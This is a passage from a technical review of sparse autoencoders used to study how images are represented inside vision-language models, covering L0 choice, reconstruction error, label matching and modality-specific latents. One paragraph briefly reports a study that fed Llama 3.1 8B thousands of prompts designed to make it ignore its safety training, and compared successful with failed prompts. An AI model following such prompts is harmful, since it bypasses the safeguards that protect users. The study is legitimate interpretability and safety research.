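$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{1}{\binom{h}{2}} \sum_{i<j} \left| \cos(d_i, d_j) \right|.$$

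On the artificial data, this average, $c_{\text{dec}}$, was lowest when the SAE's L0 matched the true value. In BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b at a range of L0 values, $c_{\text{dec}}$ rose sharply as L0 fell below about 200. SAEs with an L0 near 200 also did best on a benchmark of more than 100 classification tasks in which a simple classifier may use only a few latents.

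An L0 of 200 is only a rough guide. At layer 5 of Gemma-2-2b, $c_{\text{dec}}$ is nearly flat over a wide range above the bend, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say the test is better at ruling out values that are clearly too low than at picking the best one. At layer 12, the minimum was near 200 for BatchTopK and between 250 and 300 for JumpReLU. Even one SAE may have no single correct L0, because a value that is too high for some latents can be too low for others. The best L0 also depends on the size of the dictionary. When an SAE had only 25 latents for the 50 artificial features, the best L0 dropped from 11 to about 7.6, which is how many of the 25 most common features were active on average.

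They also looked through publicly available SAEs and found that an L0 below 100 is very common, even for large models. If their analysis is right, many SAEs that researchers use as a reference are too sparse, and their L0 on text reflects a design choice rather than the number of features the text contains. A visual token with a matching L0 would still show that the SAE activates a similar number of features for images and text.

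Running text through the same SAE removes part of this problem, especially in comparisons across layers, because each layer has its own SAE, possibly with a different L0. Dividing image L0 by text L0 also helps, but the ratio still depends on the SAE's sparsity. In the earlier calculation, doubling the vector's length multiplied the count by about 50. With thresholds at 2.5 standard deviations instead of 3, doubling the length would raise the count from 102 to 1,731, only a 17-fold increase. The same change in length therefore produces an increase about three times as large in the sparser SAE, so it would be sensible to repeat any comparison with several SAEs of different L0.

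### Unfamiliar input

An SAE learns to describe the activations in its training data with few latents, but its training does not ensure that it can do so for other inputs. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) tested this with typos. They trained a 25-million-parameter GPT-2 model on TinyStories, a collection of simple machine-written stories that should contain no typos, and trained SAEs on the same text. The model read one character at a time and each typo kept the word's length, so the typos did not change how the text was divided into tokens.

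The number of distinct latents active somewhere in the text rose almost linearly as typos were added. At layer 6 of 8, it was nearly 30% higher with a typo in every word than for clean text. Llama 3.1 8B showed the same trend when exam questions contained typos, and its accuracy fell from 66.7% to 51.0% with typos in 5% of the words.

This is a count of distinct latents over a whole text, so it could rise even if each token activated no more latents than before. A second experiment used a measure closer to the L0 in the visual-token studies. Suresh and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B nearly 10,000 prompts designed to make it ignore its safety training. Prompts that succeeded had a higher L0 on their final token than prompts that failed. The researchers interpret the successful prompts as less familiar to the model. This is plausible, but the prompts also differ in content, so the typo experiment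 shows more clearly that unfamiliarity alone can raise a count.

They restricted their study to SAEs trained with an L1 penalty and left out TopK and BatchTopK, because their method needs a count that can move freely. They also combined it with reconstruction error in what they call an energy score:

$$F(x) = \frac{\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2}{s} + \sum_i z_i \log\frac{1 - p_i}{p_i}.$$

Here $s$ is the SAE's median reconstruction error on its training data, $z_i$ is the value of latent $i$, and $p_i$ is the share of training examples on which that latent fires. The first term is high when the SAE reconstructs the vector badly, and the second is high when rare latents fire strongly. With natural logarithms, a latent that fires on 1% of training examples adds 4.6 times its value, one that fires on half adds nothing, and one that fires on more than half lowers the score. At layer 6 of the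 small model, the mean score rose from 527.9 on clean text to 568.7 when half the words had typos.

Unlike L0, the score accounts for how unusual each active latent is, and it would be easy to compute for visual tokens. But it is at least as sensitive as L0 to the length of the input vector. For a ReLU SAE without biases, doubling the input vector doubles every $z_i$ and quadruples the squared error. A high energy score on visual tokens could therefore come from long vectors pointing in familiar directions.

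Milder changes than typos also affect the number of active features. He and colleagues trained their SAEs on passages of 1,024 tokens and tested them on 166 documents cut to 8,192 tokens. L0 rose from 50 to 55, and the reconstruction error over the last 1,024 tokens was 12% higher than on the training data. The documents were ordinary text, processed by the same model the SAEs were trained on, and only their length was new. They could see L0 rise only because they had replaced the TopK rule with a threshold.

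When He and colleagues ran the same SAEs on the version of Llama that Meta had trained further to follow instructions, L0 increased significantly only at the last layer. Venhoff and colleagues also applied SAEs from a base model to its instruction-following version. The Llama result suggests that this mismatch is probably not a large source of error in their counts, although they used a different family of models.

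Unfamiliar inputs can also have a low L0. If a visual token lies mostly in directions that no latent's encoder weights pick up, few latents pass their thresholds and the SAE reconstructs the token poorly. Suresh and colleagues say that an unfamiliar input may produce a high reconstruction error, a high L0 or both. A low L0 is therefore evidence of a familiar input only when the reconstruction error is also low. That error has to be judged relative to the vector's length, since longer vectors leave more to reconstruct.

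This affects how to interpret the fall in L0 that Venhoff and colleagues observed for visual tokens in the middle-to-late layers. After many layers, a large part of a visual token consists of vectors added by modules that learned from text. The SAE at that layer learned from text activations containing the same kind of additions, so L0 and reconstruction error should both be lower for visual tokens there than in the early layers.

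L0 and the reconstruction error could fall even if a visual token had lost all information about the picture. Suppose the layers gradually turned every visual token into the same vector, one typical of a common word such as "the". A text SAE would reconstruct it with an ordinary number of latents and a small error, whether the photograph showed a dog or a bridge. L0 and the error would also fall if the model represented the dog through its language features, so the fall doesn't show which explanation is right. Venhoff and colleagues say their findings go beyond detecting unfamiliar input because they also identify the specific features that represent the image. That part of the claim depends on the text labels of the active latents, not on their number.

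## The layer-by-layer test of visual tokens against language features

A fall in the number of active latents has several possible causes, so Venhoff and colleagues also measured how well a text SAE reconstructs each visual token, and had a judge model check whether the text labels of the strongest latents fit the picture. They presented the experiment in June 2025 at a workshop of CVPR, a large computer vision conference. The design follows LiMBeR, which had shown that a frozen language model can use visual tokens. The new experiment looked for the layer at which visual tokens start to resemble text.

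### The model

The frozen encoder, CLIP ViT-L/14, turns an image into 256 patch vectors of 1,024 numbers each. The adapter converts each vector into one of 2,304 numbers, the size Gemma-2-2b-it uses for each token. Training changes only the adapter's 1,024 × 2,304 weights and 2,304 biases, about 2.4 million parameters, compared with about 2.6 billion in Gemma.

The visual tokens come directly after the start-of-text token, and the question follows them. Tokens in Gemma cannot attend to later tokens, so information can flow from the image to the question but not from the question to the image. If a visual token deep in the model activates a latent for "bus", the question cannot have caused it.

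Training used the data from LLaVA-1.5, a widely used open vision-language model. In the first stage, the adapter made a single pass over 595,000 images with captions. In the second, it made three passes over 665,000 examples containing an instruction or question about an image, at a much lower learning rate.

The team compared the finished model with two versions of LLaVA whose language models had also learned from images:

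| Benchmark | CLIP + frozen Gemma-2-2b-it | LLaVA-v1-7B | LLaVA-v1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MME, perception | 920 | 832 | 1,506 |
| MME, cognition | 291 | 244 | 302 |
| LLaVA-Bench, overall | 50.3 | 57.2 | 61.8 |
| GQA, exact match | 39.6% | not reported | 62.0% |
| POPE, accuracy | 72.6% | 69.2% | 87.0% |

That is respectable for so few trainable parameters, though the model is clearly weaker than LLaVA-v1.5. On POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about whether a named object is in the picture, its precision of 68.1% and recall of 84.9% imply that it wrongly answered yes to about 40% of the questions about absent objects. The model does use the images, but the information it extracts from them is often wrong.

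### Three measures at every layer

The text SAEs came from Gemma Scope, which covers the residual stream after each of the 26 layers. For each layer $\ell$, Venhoff and colleagues ran the matching SAE on the visual tokens $V_\ell^i$ and averaged the squared reconstruction error:

$$E_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert V_\ell^i - \mathrm{SAE}_\ell(V_\ell^i) \rVert_2^2.$$

They expected a steep drop in $E_\ell$ to mark the point where visual information enters the language model's representation space. They also computed the active fraction $S_\ell$ at every layer, because an SAE might reconstruct an unfamiliar vector fairly well by activating hundreds of latents. A low error is therefore more convincing when few latents are active.

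Neither number depends on what the latents stand for. For that the team used the match rate, which they computed as follows for each image and layer:

1. Run the SAE on all 256 visual tokens.
2. Discard every latent that fires on more than 5% of the image dataset, or on more than 0.5% of the text dataset behind the labels.
3. Keep the three latents that fire most strongly anywhere in the image.
4. Ask GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, whether any of the three labels strongly matches a concept in the image.

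The match rate is the share of images for which the answer is yes. If $T_\ell(I_k)$ is the set of three labels for image $k$, then

$$M_\ell = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{at least one label in } T_\ell(I_k) \text{ matches } I_k\big].$$

A match requires only one fitting label, so $M_\ell$ is higher than the share of labels that fit. If each of three labels independently had a 20% chance of fitting, the match rate would be $1 - 0.8^3$, or about 49%.

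The filter in step 2 is meant to remove uninterpretable latents that fire on almost everything, but it may also remove many others. Venhoff and colleagues don't specify whether the 5% refers to images or to individual visual tokens. If it refers to images, the filter would remove a working "person" latent, since people appear in far more than 5% of ordinary photographs. It would also remove a latent that fired at random on just 0.02% of visual tokens, because with 256 tokens per image, that latent would fire in one image out of twenty.

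If the limit refers to tokens, it excludes few latents except in layers where many fire. The active fraction equals the average firing frequency, so if visual tokens in some early layer activated 10% of the dictionary, the average latent would be over the limit. On either reading, a high active fraction tends to shrink the pool of latents from which the top three are chosen. The match rate could therefore rise at the layer where the active fraction falls partly because the filter no longer removes good candidates, so agreement between the two measures is weaker confirmation than it would be if they were independent.

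### The text baseline

The team computed the match rate on 1,000 examples, and the error and the active fraction on 5,000 examples from the second-stage training data. The adapter had probably already been trained on those 5,000 pictures, but this is a minor worry because its 2.4 million parameters can't memorise much about more than a million examples.

For comparison, they turned each example into pure text. The text began "Consider the following information:", then gave the answer, which contains the relevant visual information, and ended with the question. For a photograph of a bus, it might state that the bus is red and then ask what colour it is. They ran this text through the same Gemma model without an image. They also measured the error and the active fraction on the text tokens that follow the image in the vision-language model. They excluded these tokens from the match rate because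 a question that mentions a bus activates bus latents regardless of the picture.

This is a sensible baseline, although the answer covers only what the question asked and a photograph shows much more. Text length could also shift the baseline. Lieberum and colleagues found that reconstruction error on text rises quickly from near zero over the first few tokens and then levels off, so a short text has a somewhat lower average error than a long one. That would make 256 visual tokens look slightly worse than they should.

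The other detail has the opposite effect. Chat models normally receive a fixed prefix before the user's message. Lieberum and colleagues excluded these prefix tokens when they trained SAEs on an instruction-tuned Gemma, because the tokens' vectors are much longer than those of other tokens. Venhoff and colleagues excluded only the start token. If their prompts contained the prefix, it would have raised the average error on text and made the visual tokens look closer to text. Both effects probably affect the size of the gap more than the layer where it closes.

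### Convergence near layer 18

All three measures converge around layer 18 of 26, by which point the reconstruction error and the active fraction of visual tokens have fallen and the match rate has risen steeply. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that visual representations are "fully mapped onto LLM features in these layers" and misaligned in earlier ones.

They present the result as curves and set no rule for when two curves have converged, so "around layer 18" is a judgement made by eye. One possible rule would be the first layer after which the error on visual tokens stays within 10% of the error on text. The exact layer matters less than the general pattern, which Kravets and colleagues also found in two Gemma models but not in LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct.

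A work-in-progress write-up by Chen, Gallifant and colleagues supports a similar trend. They ran text SAEs from the first generation of Gemma 2B on a LLaVA-style model, using images from CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. At layer 0, the most common latent for dolphin pictures had a label about cooking recipes and server deployment and appeared for 30 of 100 images. At layer 10, the most common latent had a label about underwater animals and marine research and appeared for 88. The comparison is less clean than the frozen-Gemma experiment because LLaVA training also changes the language model, so the SAEs describe a slightly different network from the one being tested.

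*Line of Sight* (2025) trained SAEs on a vision-language model itself and also found representations that become more multimodal from layer to layer.

### From the curves to the conclusion

Laid out in steps, the argument is roughly this:

1. Gemma stays frozen, so the features it has for representing images are the ones it learned from text.
2. The SAE at each layer is an accurate snapshot of those features.
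3. If the SAE rebuilds a visual token with a small error and about as few latents as it uses on text, the token is made up of language features.
4. Matching labels show that these latents encode what is in the picture.
5. Visual tokens meet these conditions from about layer 18 onwards and not before.

Freezing Gemma's weights does not guarantee what the first step requires, because the adapter can still feed Gemma vectors that no text would produce. SAE measurements are needed to determine whether Gemma has established features for the resulting representations.

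Venhoff and colleagues chose SAEs over a simpler tool, the logit lens. The logit lens multiplies an internal vector by the model's final matrix, which scores possible next words, and lists the words with the highest scores. This works only in later layers, where the model's vectors already resemble its final output. If a logit-lens study found that visual tokens become meaningful late, that might be only because the logit lens doesn't work in earlier layers. Gemma Scope has a separate SAE for every layer, so in principle it can detect language features at layer 3 as well as at layer 20.

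That is a good reason to prefer SAEs, and Krojer and colleagues note that the logit lens tends to work best in later layers. But text SAEs have their own bias against early layers, because visual tokens probably differ most from text just after the adapter. A poor fit in early layers could therefore mean that the tokens contain no language features, or that they do but the SAE can't detect them in an unfamiliar setting.

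### Which SAEs, and from which model

Google trained the SAEs on the base model, Gemma-2-2b, but the experiment used the version that Google had trained further to follow instructions. The abstract's description of the SAEs as "perfectly aligned with the unchanged language model" is therefore not quite right.

Lieberum and colleagues tested how much such a switch matters, mostly on the larger Gemma 2 9B. They had the instruction-tuned model write 1,024 responses, replaced its internal vectors with SAE reconstructions, and measured how much worse it became at predicting the text. SAEs from the base model worsened prediction only slightly more than SAEs trained on the instruction-tuned model, though the gap was larger for reconstruction error. They suggest that instruction training mostly changes how strongly the model uses its existing features, and adds some chat-specific ones that have little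 effect on the next word.

For the 2B model, they had no instruction-tuned SAEs to compare with, but they report that the base SAEs transfer well, judging by reconstruction error on user prompts. The evidence is therefore weaker for the exact model used in the visual-token experiment. The mismatch is still unlikely to be a serious problem, because the text baseline went through the same instruction-tuned model, so a general loss of accuracy would affect both curves.

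The choice of base SAEs could matter more. Gemma Scope has residual-stream SAEs with 16,384 and 65,536 latents at every layer of the 2B model, each in several versions. Venhoff and colleagues don't report the width or L0 of the SAEs they used, or any results for a second set.

Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues latents and their labels, reports a mean L0 of 80.5 on text for one of the layer-12 SAEs on its page *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k*. This means that, on average, 0.49% of the SAE's 16,384 latents are active.

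According to Google's *gemma-scope-2b-pt-res*, the download page for these SAEs, the default SAE at each layer is the one whose average L0 is closest to 100. The page also lists a layer-20 SAE with an L0 of 71. Moving from a layer-12 SAE to this one would lower the active fraction on text from 0.49% to 0.43%, just because the SAEs differ. The gap between the visual and text curves at each layer is therefore more informative than the shape of the visual-token curve alone.

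### An error that depends on vector length

The error $E_\ell$ is a squared distance with no correction for the vector's length. For the layer-12 SAE, Neuronpedia lists an average input length of 149 and a mean squared error of 1.54 per coordinate. The error adds up to about 3,500 over 2,304 coordinates, or 16% of the squared length. A visual token twice as long with the same percentage error would have an error of about 14,200.

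Part of the gap between visual tokens and text may therefore come from their difference in length. In the earlier example, where the ratio of the two lengths falls from 5 to 1.4 over 26 layers, the ratio of the errors would fall from 25 to about 1.9 even if the SAE fit visual tokens no better. Length also affects the active fraction in Gemma. When Lieberum and colleagues rescaled the instruction-tuned model's activations to the average length of the base model's, the SAEs' L0 fell.

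Changes in vector length could also strengthen the experiment's result. Li and colleagues explain that vectors in models of this type tend to get longer with depth, because each layer adds to the running sum and nothing scales it back. If this holds for visual tokens in Gemma, their squared error should increase with depth when the SAE fits equally well at every layer. The reported error decreases instead, which would then mean that the SAE fits visual tokens considerably better in later layers. Computing the vectors' lengths is easy and would show whether they do grow with depth.

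Comparisons between experiments have a similar problem. *Implicit Multimodal Alignment* (2024) found that token lengths kept increasing during training in a model built on Vicuna, a different language model. Two teams with the same architecture could therefore get different values of $E_\ell$ if one trained its adapter for longer.

Lieberum and colleagues use a measure that avoids this, the fraction of variance unexplained:

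$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\sum_i \lVert x_i - \hat{x}_i \rVert_2^2}{\sum_i \lVert x_i - \bar{x} \rVert_2^2},$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average vector in the dataset. It compares the SAE with the crudest possible guess, which is to predict the average every time. For the layer-12 SAE on text it is about 0.25.

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), computed over visual tokens alone, would also show whether the SAE captures the differences between images. Suppose every visual token is the sum of a shared vector of length 10 and an orthogonal, image-dependent vector of length 1. An SAE that reconstructs the shared vector perfectly and misses the rest has a squared error of 1 against a squared length of 101, or about 1%, which looks excellent. But if the image-dependent vectors average to zero, the FVU is 1, meaning the SAE has captured nothing about the individual images.

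### What the labels add

The match rate supports Venhoff and colleagues' claim that their experiment does more than detect unfamiliar input. If every visual token had turned into something like the word "the", the tokens would pass the other two tests, but a picture of a dolphin would not produce a label about dolphins. Since visual tokens can't receive information from the question, a rising match rate is evidence that some late-layer latents respond to image content in ways that fit their text labels. The strength of that evidence depends partly on how often labels would match by chance, which the experiment did not measure.

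This test gives much weaker evidence that the representations are *fully* mapped. With 256 visual tokens and about 80 active latents on each, an image produces about 20,000 activations, but the judge receives the labels of only three latents. The selection also favours long vectors, because latents tend to fire more strongly on them. In a model with the same encoder and language model, Kravets and colleagues found that the strongest activations came from only about five different tokens per image across all layers. An image could therefore count as a match at layer 18 even if the SAE produced no meaningful features for the other 250 or so tokens. Drawing visual tokens at random and checking the top label of each would better show how much of the image the language features cover.

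A label can also fit the word for an object rather than the object itself. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, Chen and colleagues found a layer-12 latent labelled as being about cloud computing and infrastructure that appeared for 89 of 100 pictures of clouds in the sky. This suggests that by layer 12 the visual tokens had come close to the word "cloud", including its computing sense. A strict judge would reject the label, even though the latent is clearly not responding at random. A match rate can therefore miss real connections between images and language as well as overstate them.

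### Whether the early layers are misaligned

*What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) presents evidence that visual tokens are already partly aligned with the model's word embeddings when they enter the model. According to the paper, it is commonly believed that visual tokens align with text only from the middle layers onwards, and much of the support for this belief comes from the logit lens. Krojer and colleagues compared visual tokens with text vectors from several layers and found that most of the visual tokens were interpretable at every layer they studied.

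Their results suggest one way to reconcile this with the SAE curves. Visual tokens in the earliest layers most resembled text vectors from the middle of the model, roughly layers 8 to 16. If Gemma behaves the same way, an SAE trained on layer-2 text would make a layer-2 visual token look misaligned because the token resembles text from later layers. One could test this with little compute by running the middle-layer SAEs on early visual tokens, after adjusting the length of the token vectors.

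Such a test would also bear on Venhoff and colleagues' inference that the middle-to-late layers are more naturally aligned with the image encoder's output than the early layers are. They suggest that designers of vision-language models should take this into account. But a visual token at layer 18 has already been processed by Gemma's earlier layers, which may have produced the alignment. The measurements can't distinguish between these two explanations because they compare each layer's tokens with the same layer's SAE.

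The SAE's latents can evidently carry usable information about an image even when their labels don't describe it. Chen and colleagues trained simple classifiers to recognise the 100 classes from the latents alone. Layer 10 gave the best results, but layer 6 did moderately well, even though its most common latent for dolphins had a label about the title of a book, *The Blue Zones*.

*Line of Sight* intervened on a vision-language model's activations and found that image information moves into the text tokens in the early-to-middle layers. If the same is true of the frozen Gemma, much of what the model needs for its answer has left the visual tokens before layer 18, and the text SAEs fit those tokens best in the layers where they matter least to the answer. One could check this with the method Lieberum and colleagues used on text, by replacing the visual tokens at a given layer with their SAE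 reconstructions and measuring how much worse the answers get. On text, Neuronpedia reports that inserting the layer-12 SAE's reconstructions raises the prediction loss only from 2.94 to 3.05, although they leave a quarter of the variance unexplained.

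## Whether images and text activate the same features

In the frozen Gemma experiment, by the late layers the text SAE used about as many latents for a visual token as for a text token. A matching count doesn't mean the two share any latents. Shuffling the latent indices in every image code, while leaving the text codes alone, would keep each image's L0 the same but could reduce the number of latents a photograph shares with its caption from fifty to none.

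Reconstruction error does change under such a reshuffling, because each latent has its own decoder direction. But low error on both modalities doesn't guarantee that they share latents either. An SAE could use half its dictionary for images and the other half for text, and reconstruct both well with equal L0. An SAE trained only on text can't split this way, because all its working latents fire on some text. It could still, in principle, reconstruct a photograph of a dog from latents that fire on unrelated text, such as text about tax forms.

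### Overlap and chance

The obvious remedy is to count the shared latents. If an image token and a text token each activate 50 latents chosen at random from 16,384, they share on average

$$\frac{50 \times 50}{16{,}384} \approx 0.15.$$

About 86% of such pairs share nothing, and fewer than one in a million share five. The usual measure of overlap is the Jaccard index, the number of shared latents divided by the number active on at least one of the two inputs:

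$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

Two sets of 50 latents with 10 in common have a Jaccard index of 10/90, or 0.11, compared with about 0.0015 for random sets of that size. The index also falls when the sets differ in size. If one token activates 50 latents and the other 200, the index cannot exceed 0.25, even if the larger set contains all of the smaller one. A visual token whose vector is long enough to activate too many latents would therefore look less like text on this measure. Dividing the number of shared latents by the size of the smaller set avoids this, but then a token that activates half the dictionary would seem to overlap with every other token.

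Random sets are too easy a baseline because some latents fire far more often than others. If $p_j^{\text{img}}$ and $p_j^{\text{txt}}$ are the firing frequencies of latent $j$ on each modality, an unrelated image token and text token share on average $\sum_j p_j^{\text{img}} p_j^{\text{txt}}$ latents. If 20 of the 50 active latents fire on every token and the other 30 are random, the expected overlap is just over 20 latents, which gives a Jaccard index of 0.25. That is about 160 times the value for random sets, even though the overlap doesn't depend on what the image shows.

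The comparison that matters is between an image's overlap with its own caption and its overlap with somebody else's. If $A_i$ is the set for image $i$ and $B_k$ the set for caption $k$, the quantity of interest is

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\,[J(A_i, B_i)] - \mathbb{E}\,[J(A_i, B_k)], \qquad k \neq i.$$

*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) applies the same logic to text, varying one property at a time. It compares the latents active on a Serbian sentence in Cyrillic with those active on the same sentence in Latin letters, which isolates the script. It also compares them with the latents active on a Russian version in Cyrillic, which isolates the language.

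Testing whether an image and its caption activate the same features depends heavily on which wrong caption is used for comparison. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (2024) compared image patches with the nouns in captions, using the logit lens rather than an SAE. Its control was the caption that shared the fewest nouns with the right one, and in two vision-language models, LLaVA and Chameleon, the right caption matched the patches better. *Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which also needed mismatched pairs, accepted a wrong caption only if a sentence-embedding model gave it a similarity below 0.2 to the image's real captions. These are sensible ways to ensure that a caption is wrong, but they also make the test easy to pass. A photograph of a dog could match its own caption better than one about an airport just because the photograph and its caption share a latent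 for "animal" or "grass". Using a caption about a cat on the same lawn as the wrong one would show whether they also share a latent for dogs.

Another problem is that pooling over a whole image raises the overlap expected by chance. In the earlier example with 100 random latents on each of 256 visual tokens, about 13,000 of the 16,384 latents are active on at least one token, so the image would share about 79% of any caption's latents by chance. Comparing single tokens, or only the strongest few latents in each image, keeps this chance overlap low.

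Venhoff and colleagues ran the same SAEs on each image and on a text version of the same example, which gives the sets needed for $\Delta$, but none of their three measures is overlap.

### Sparse codes that split by modality

In one well-documented case, images and text both have sparse codes but mostly activate different latents. Papadimitriou and colleagues trained SAEs on four models that place images and text in a joint space: CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP2 and AIMv2. A matching picture and caption have similar vectors in that space, so one might expect them to activate similar latents. The team used 600,000 embeddings from COCO, a standard set of captioned photographs, and normalised them first to rule out the simplest effects of vector length. Most of their analysis uses BatchTopK SAEs, which fix the average number of active latents over a batch.

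For each latent they computed a modality score, the image share of its average activation:

$$m_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{img}}[z_i]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{img}}[z_i] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{txt}}[z_i]},$$

where $z_i$ is the value of latent $i$. A latent that averages 0.03 on images and 0.01 on text has a score of 0.75. A score of 1 means that it fires only on images, and 0 that it fires only on text.

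In all four models, the histogram of scores had its two highest peaks at 0 and 1, with a smaller group of latents near the middle. The split was even sharper when each latent was weighted by its energy, which is its average value over the dataset. Nearly all the energy belonged to latents that fire almost exclusively for one modality.

BatchTopK lets L0 vary between inputs, so Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026) provide a stricter counterexample in *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders*. They trained ordinary TopK SAEs on CLIP embeddings with $k = 32$ for every image and caption, and a large proportion of the latents still did not fire across modalities.

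The split seems to hold across training runs. The latents with the most energy, which show it most clearly, stayed nearly the same across the five SigLIP2 runs described earlier, with a similarity of 0.92, compared with 0.16 for the whole dictionary. Papadimitriou and colleagues also trained SAEs on seven mixtures of data, from five images per text to five texts per image. The mixture changed how many image latents and text latents the SAE learned, but the strongest latents stayed much the same. Many of the weak, unstable latents had sensible meanings, such as yaks or Valentine's hearts, but were too rare to matter much for reconstruction.

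So the split appears in the most reproducible part of the dictionary. Reproducible features aren't necessarily correct, however, because every run minimised the same loss under the same sparsity constraint. If that combination distorts the features, it will do so in every run.

### How a threshold can split a shared direction

Papadimitriou and colleagues themselves point to one such distortion. They projected embeddings onto each latent's direction and checked how well the result separated images from text. Many directions did little better than guessing, even though their latents fired almost exclusively for one modality.

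The activation rule can produce this combination. A latent fires only on inputs far out in the tail of its score distribution, where small differences between two distributions become very large ratios. Suppose that a latent's scores on images follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that it fires above 4. Here is what happens for three different distributions of its scores on text, with equal numbers of images and texts:

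| Scores on text | Best accuracy at telling text from images with one cut-off | Share of firings that are on text |
|---|---|---|
| Same as for images | 50% | 50% |
| Mean higher by 0.5 | 60% | 88% |
| Same mean, spread 30% larger | 53% | 97% |

In the last row, the direction barely separates the modalities, yet the latent would count as a text latent in any histogram of modality scores. Under TopK or BatchTopK, the cut-off depends on the activations of other latents, so a latent can also be zeroed on one modality because other latents activate more strongly.

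Thresholding explains the split between images and text better for weak latents than for strong ones. Papadimitriou and colleagues report in their appendix that high-energy latents often separate the modalities almost perfectly, especially in CLIP and AIMv2. Those latents dominate the energy-weighted histograms, so thresholding can account for only part of the split. The rest reflects a real difference in where image and text vectors lie.

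The same effect could occur in a text SAE on a language model, where training sets each threshold to suit text. If visual tokens have a slightly smaller component along the "dog" direction than dog sentences do, the dog latent may stay silent on photographs of dogs. Low overlap is then compatible with a shared direction. (The opposite can also happen, and *Same Concept, Different Directions* (2026) explicitly models concepts whose image and text directions differ.)

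### Bridges between different latents

If a picture of a dog activates one latent and the word "dog" another, a Jaccard index treats the two as unrelated. Papadimitriou and colleagues designed the bridge score to find such pairs. With $z_{\text{img}}$ and $z_{\text{txt}}$ as row vectors holding the codes of a matching image and caption, and the latents' directions as the rows of $D$, it is

$$B = \mathbb{E}\big[z_{\text{img}}^{\top} z_{\text{txt}}\big] \odot \big(DD^{\top}\big),$$

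where $\odot$ multiplies the two matrices entry by entry. The first matrix shows how strongly latent $i$ on the image and latent $j$ on the caption are active together. The second contains the cosine similarity of their directions.

Take a dictionary of four latents, which fire on dog photographs, sentences about dogs, all photographs and all captions. The first two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.8, and all other pairs are perpendicular. The data consist of two pairs:

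- a dog photograph with image code (2, 0, 4, 0), and its caption with text code (0, 3, 0, 4);
- a photograph of an empty street with image code (0, 0, 4, 0), and its caption with text code (0, 0, 0, 4).

No latent fires on both modalities, so the Jaccard index is zero for both pairs. These are the entries with any joint activity:

| Image latent and text latent | Average joint activation | Cosine similarity | Bridge score | Joint activation expected for unrelated pairs |
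|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog photographs, dog sentences | 3 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| Dog photographs, all captions | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| All photographs, dog sentences | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| All photographs, all captions | 16 | 0 | 0 | 16 |

Joint activation alone would rank the dog pair last. Cosine similarity corrects this here only because the example makes the other directions exactly perpendicular. If the directions for "all photographs" and "all captions" had a cosine similarity of just 0.2, their bridge score would be 3.2, higher than the dog pair's, even though they carry no information about content.

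One possible fix is to subtract the last column, which is the image latent's average value times the text latent's average value. This product is the joint activation one would get by shuffling the captions. Subtracting it leaves 1.5 for the dog pair and zero for everything else. The published score does not include this correction, which is again the mismatched-caption control.

On real data, the score links a latent for pictures of surfboards to a cluster of latents for related descriptions, and a text latent for bananas to latents for pictures of bananas on tables or in people's hands. These examples are convincing, but they come from an interactive viewer and don't show how often the strongest bridges make sense.

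### How much of the split comes from the SAE

Kaushik and colleagues argue that a dictionary that shares no latents between images and text can always be improved. They prove that if matching embeddings are similar and such a dictionary describes each embedding with $K$ latents, then a larger dictionary exists in which every matching pair has codes with a positive inner product, using at most $K + 1$ latents per embedding. The larger dictionary needs one extra latent per training pair, so building it in practice would amount to memorising the dataset. Still, the theorem shows that a fully split dictionary doesn't prove that the embeddings lack shared structure.

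Their practical method adds a penalty on the codes $z$ and $w$ of a matching pair:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{gs}}(z, w) = \sum_i \sqrt{z_i^2 + w_i^2}.$$

If the image and the caption each activate one latent with value 1, the penalty is 2 when the latents differ and about 1.41 when they coincide. The method also masks the same random subset of latents for both inputs during training. With $k$ still at 32, many more latents fired on both images and text. Matching images to text also improved. On CIFAR-10, a ten-class image benchmark, comparing image codes with class-name codes gave the right class 84% of the time, against 66% for the ordinary SAE and 92% for the original CLIP embeddings. The same embeddings and L0 budget can therefore produce little overlap or a good deal of it, depending on how the SAE is trained.

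*Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with a different penalty, which favors similar codes for matching images and captions. The ordinary and modified SAEs both had a target L0 of 20 and reconstructed the embeddings about equally well. The paper then compares the image-caption alignment from latents active in both modalities with the alignment from single-modality latents, as a ratio. The penalty raised this ratio in all six models tested, from 0.33 to 4.2 in one version of CLIP but only from 1.4 to 2.2 in SigLIP.

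They take this as evidence against Papadimitriou and colleagues' view that single-modality latents account for much of the connection between images and text. Because a penalty that rewards sharing could create sharing that isn't in the data, they also tested both SAEs on artificial data with known concepts. When each shared concept had somewhat different directions in the two modalities, both SAEs recovered the concepts equally well, so the penalty had not created false sharing. When the directions were identical, the ordinary SAE matched the true pattern of use with an accuracy of only 0.29, compared with 0.52 for the modified one. An ordinary SAE can therefore miss sharing that is present, although the modified SAE's accuracy was not high either.

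Deleting the single-modality latents gives a more direct test. In five of the six models, deleting them barely affected how well the modified SAE's reconstructions matched images to captions. In the smaller CLIP model, recall dropped by about 0.13, so some of its single-modality latents carried shared content.

The activation rule also affects how many shared latents are found. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) found more with an SAE that selects latents one at a time, each fitting what the previous ones left over. This SAE tends to account for modality first and shared content later.

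### Inside a language model

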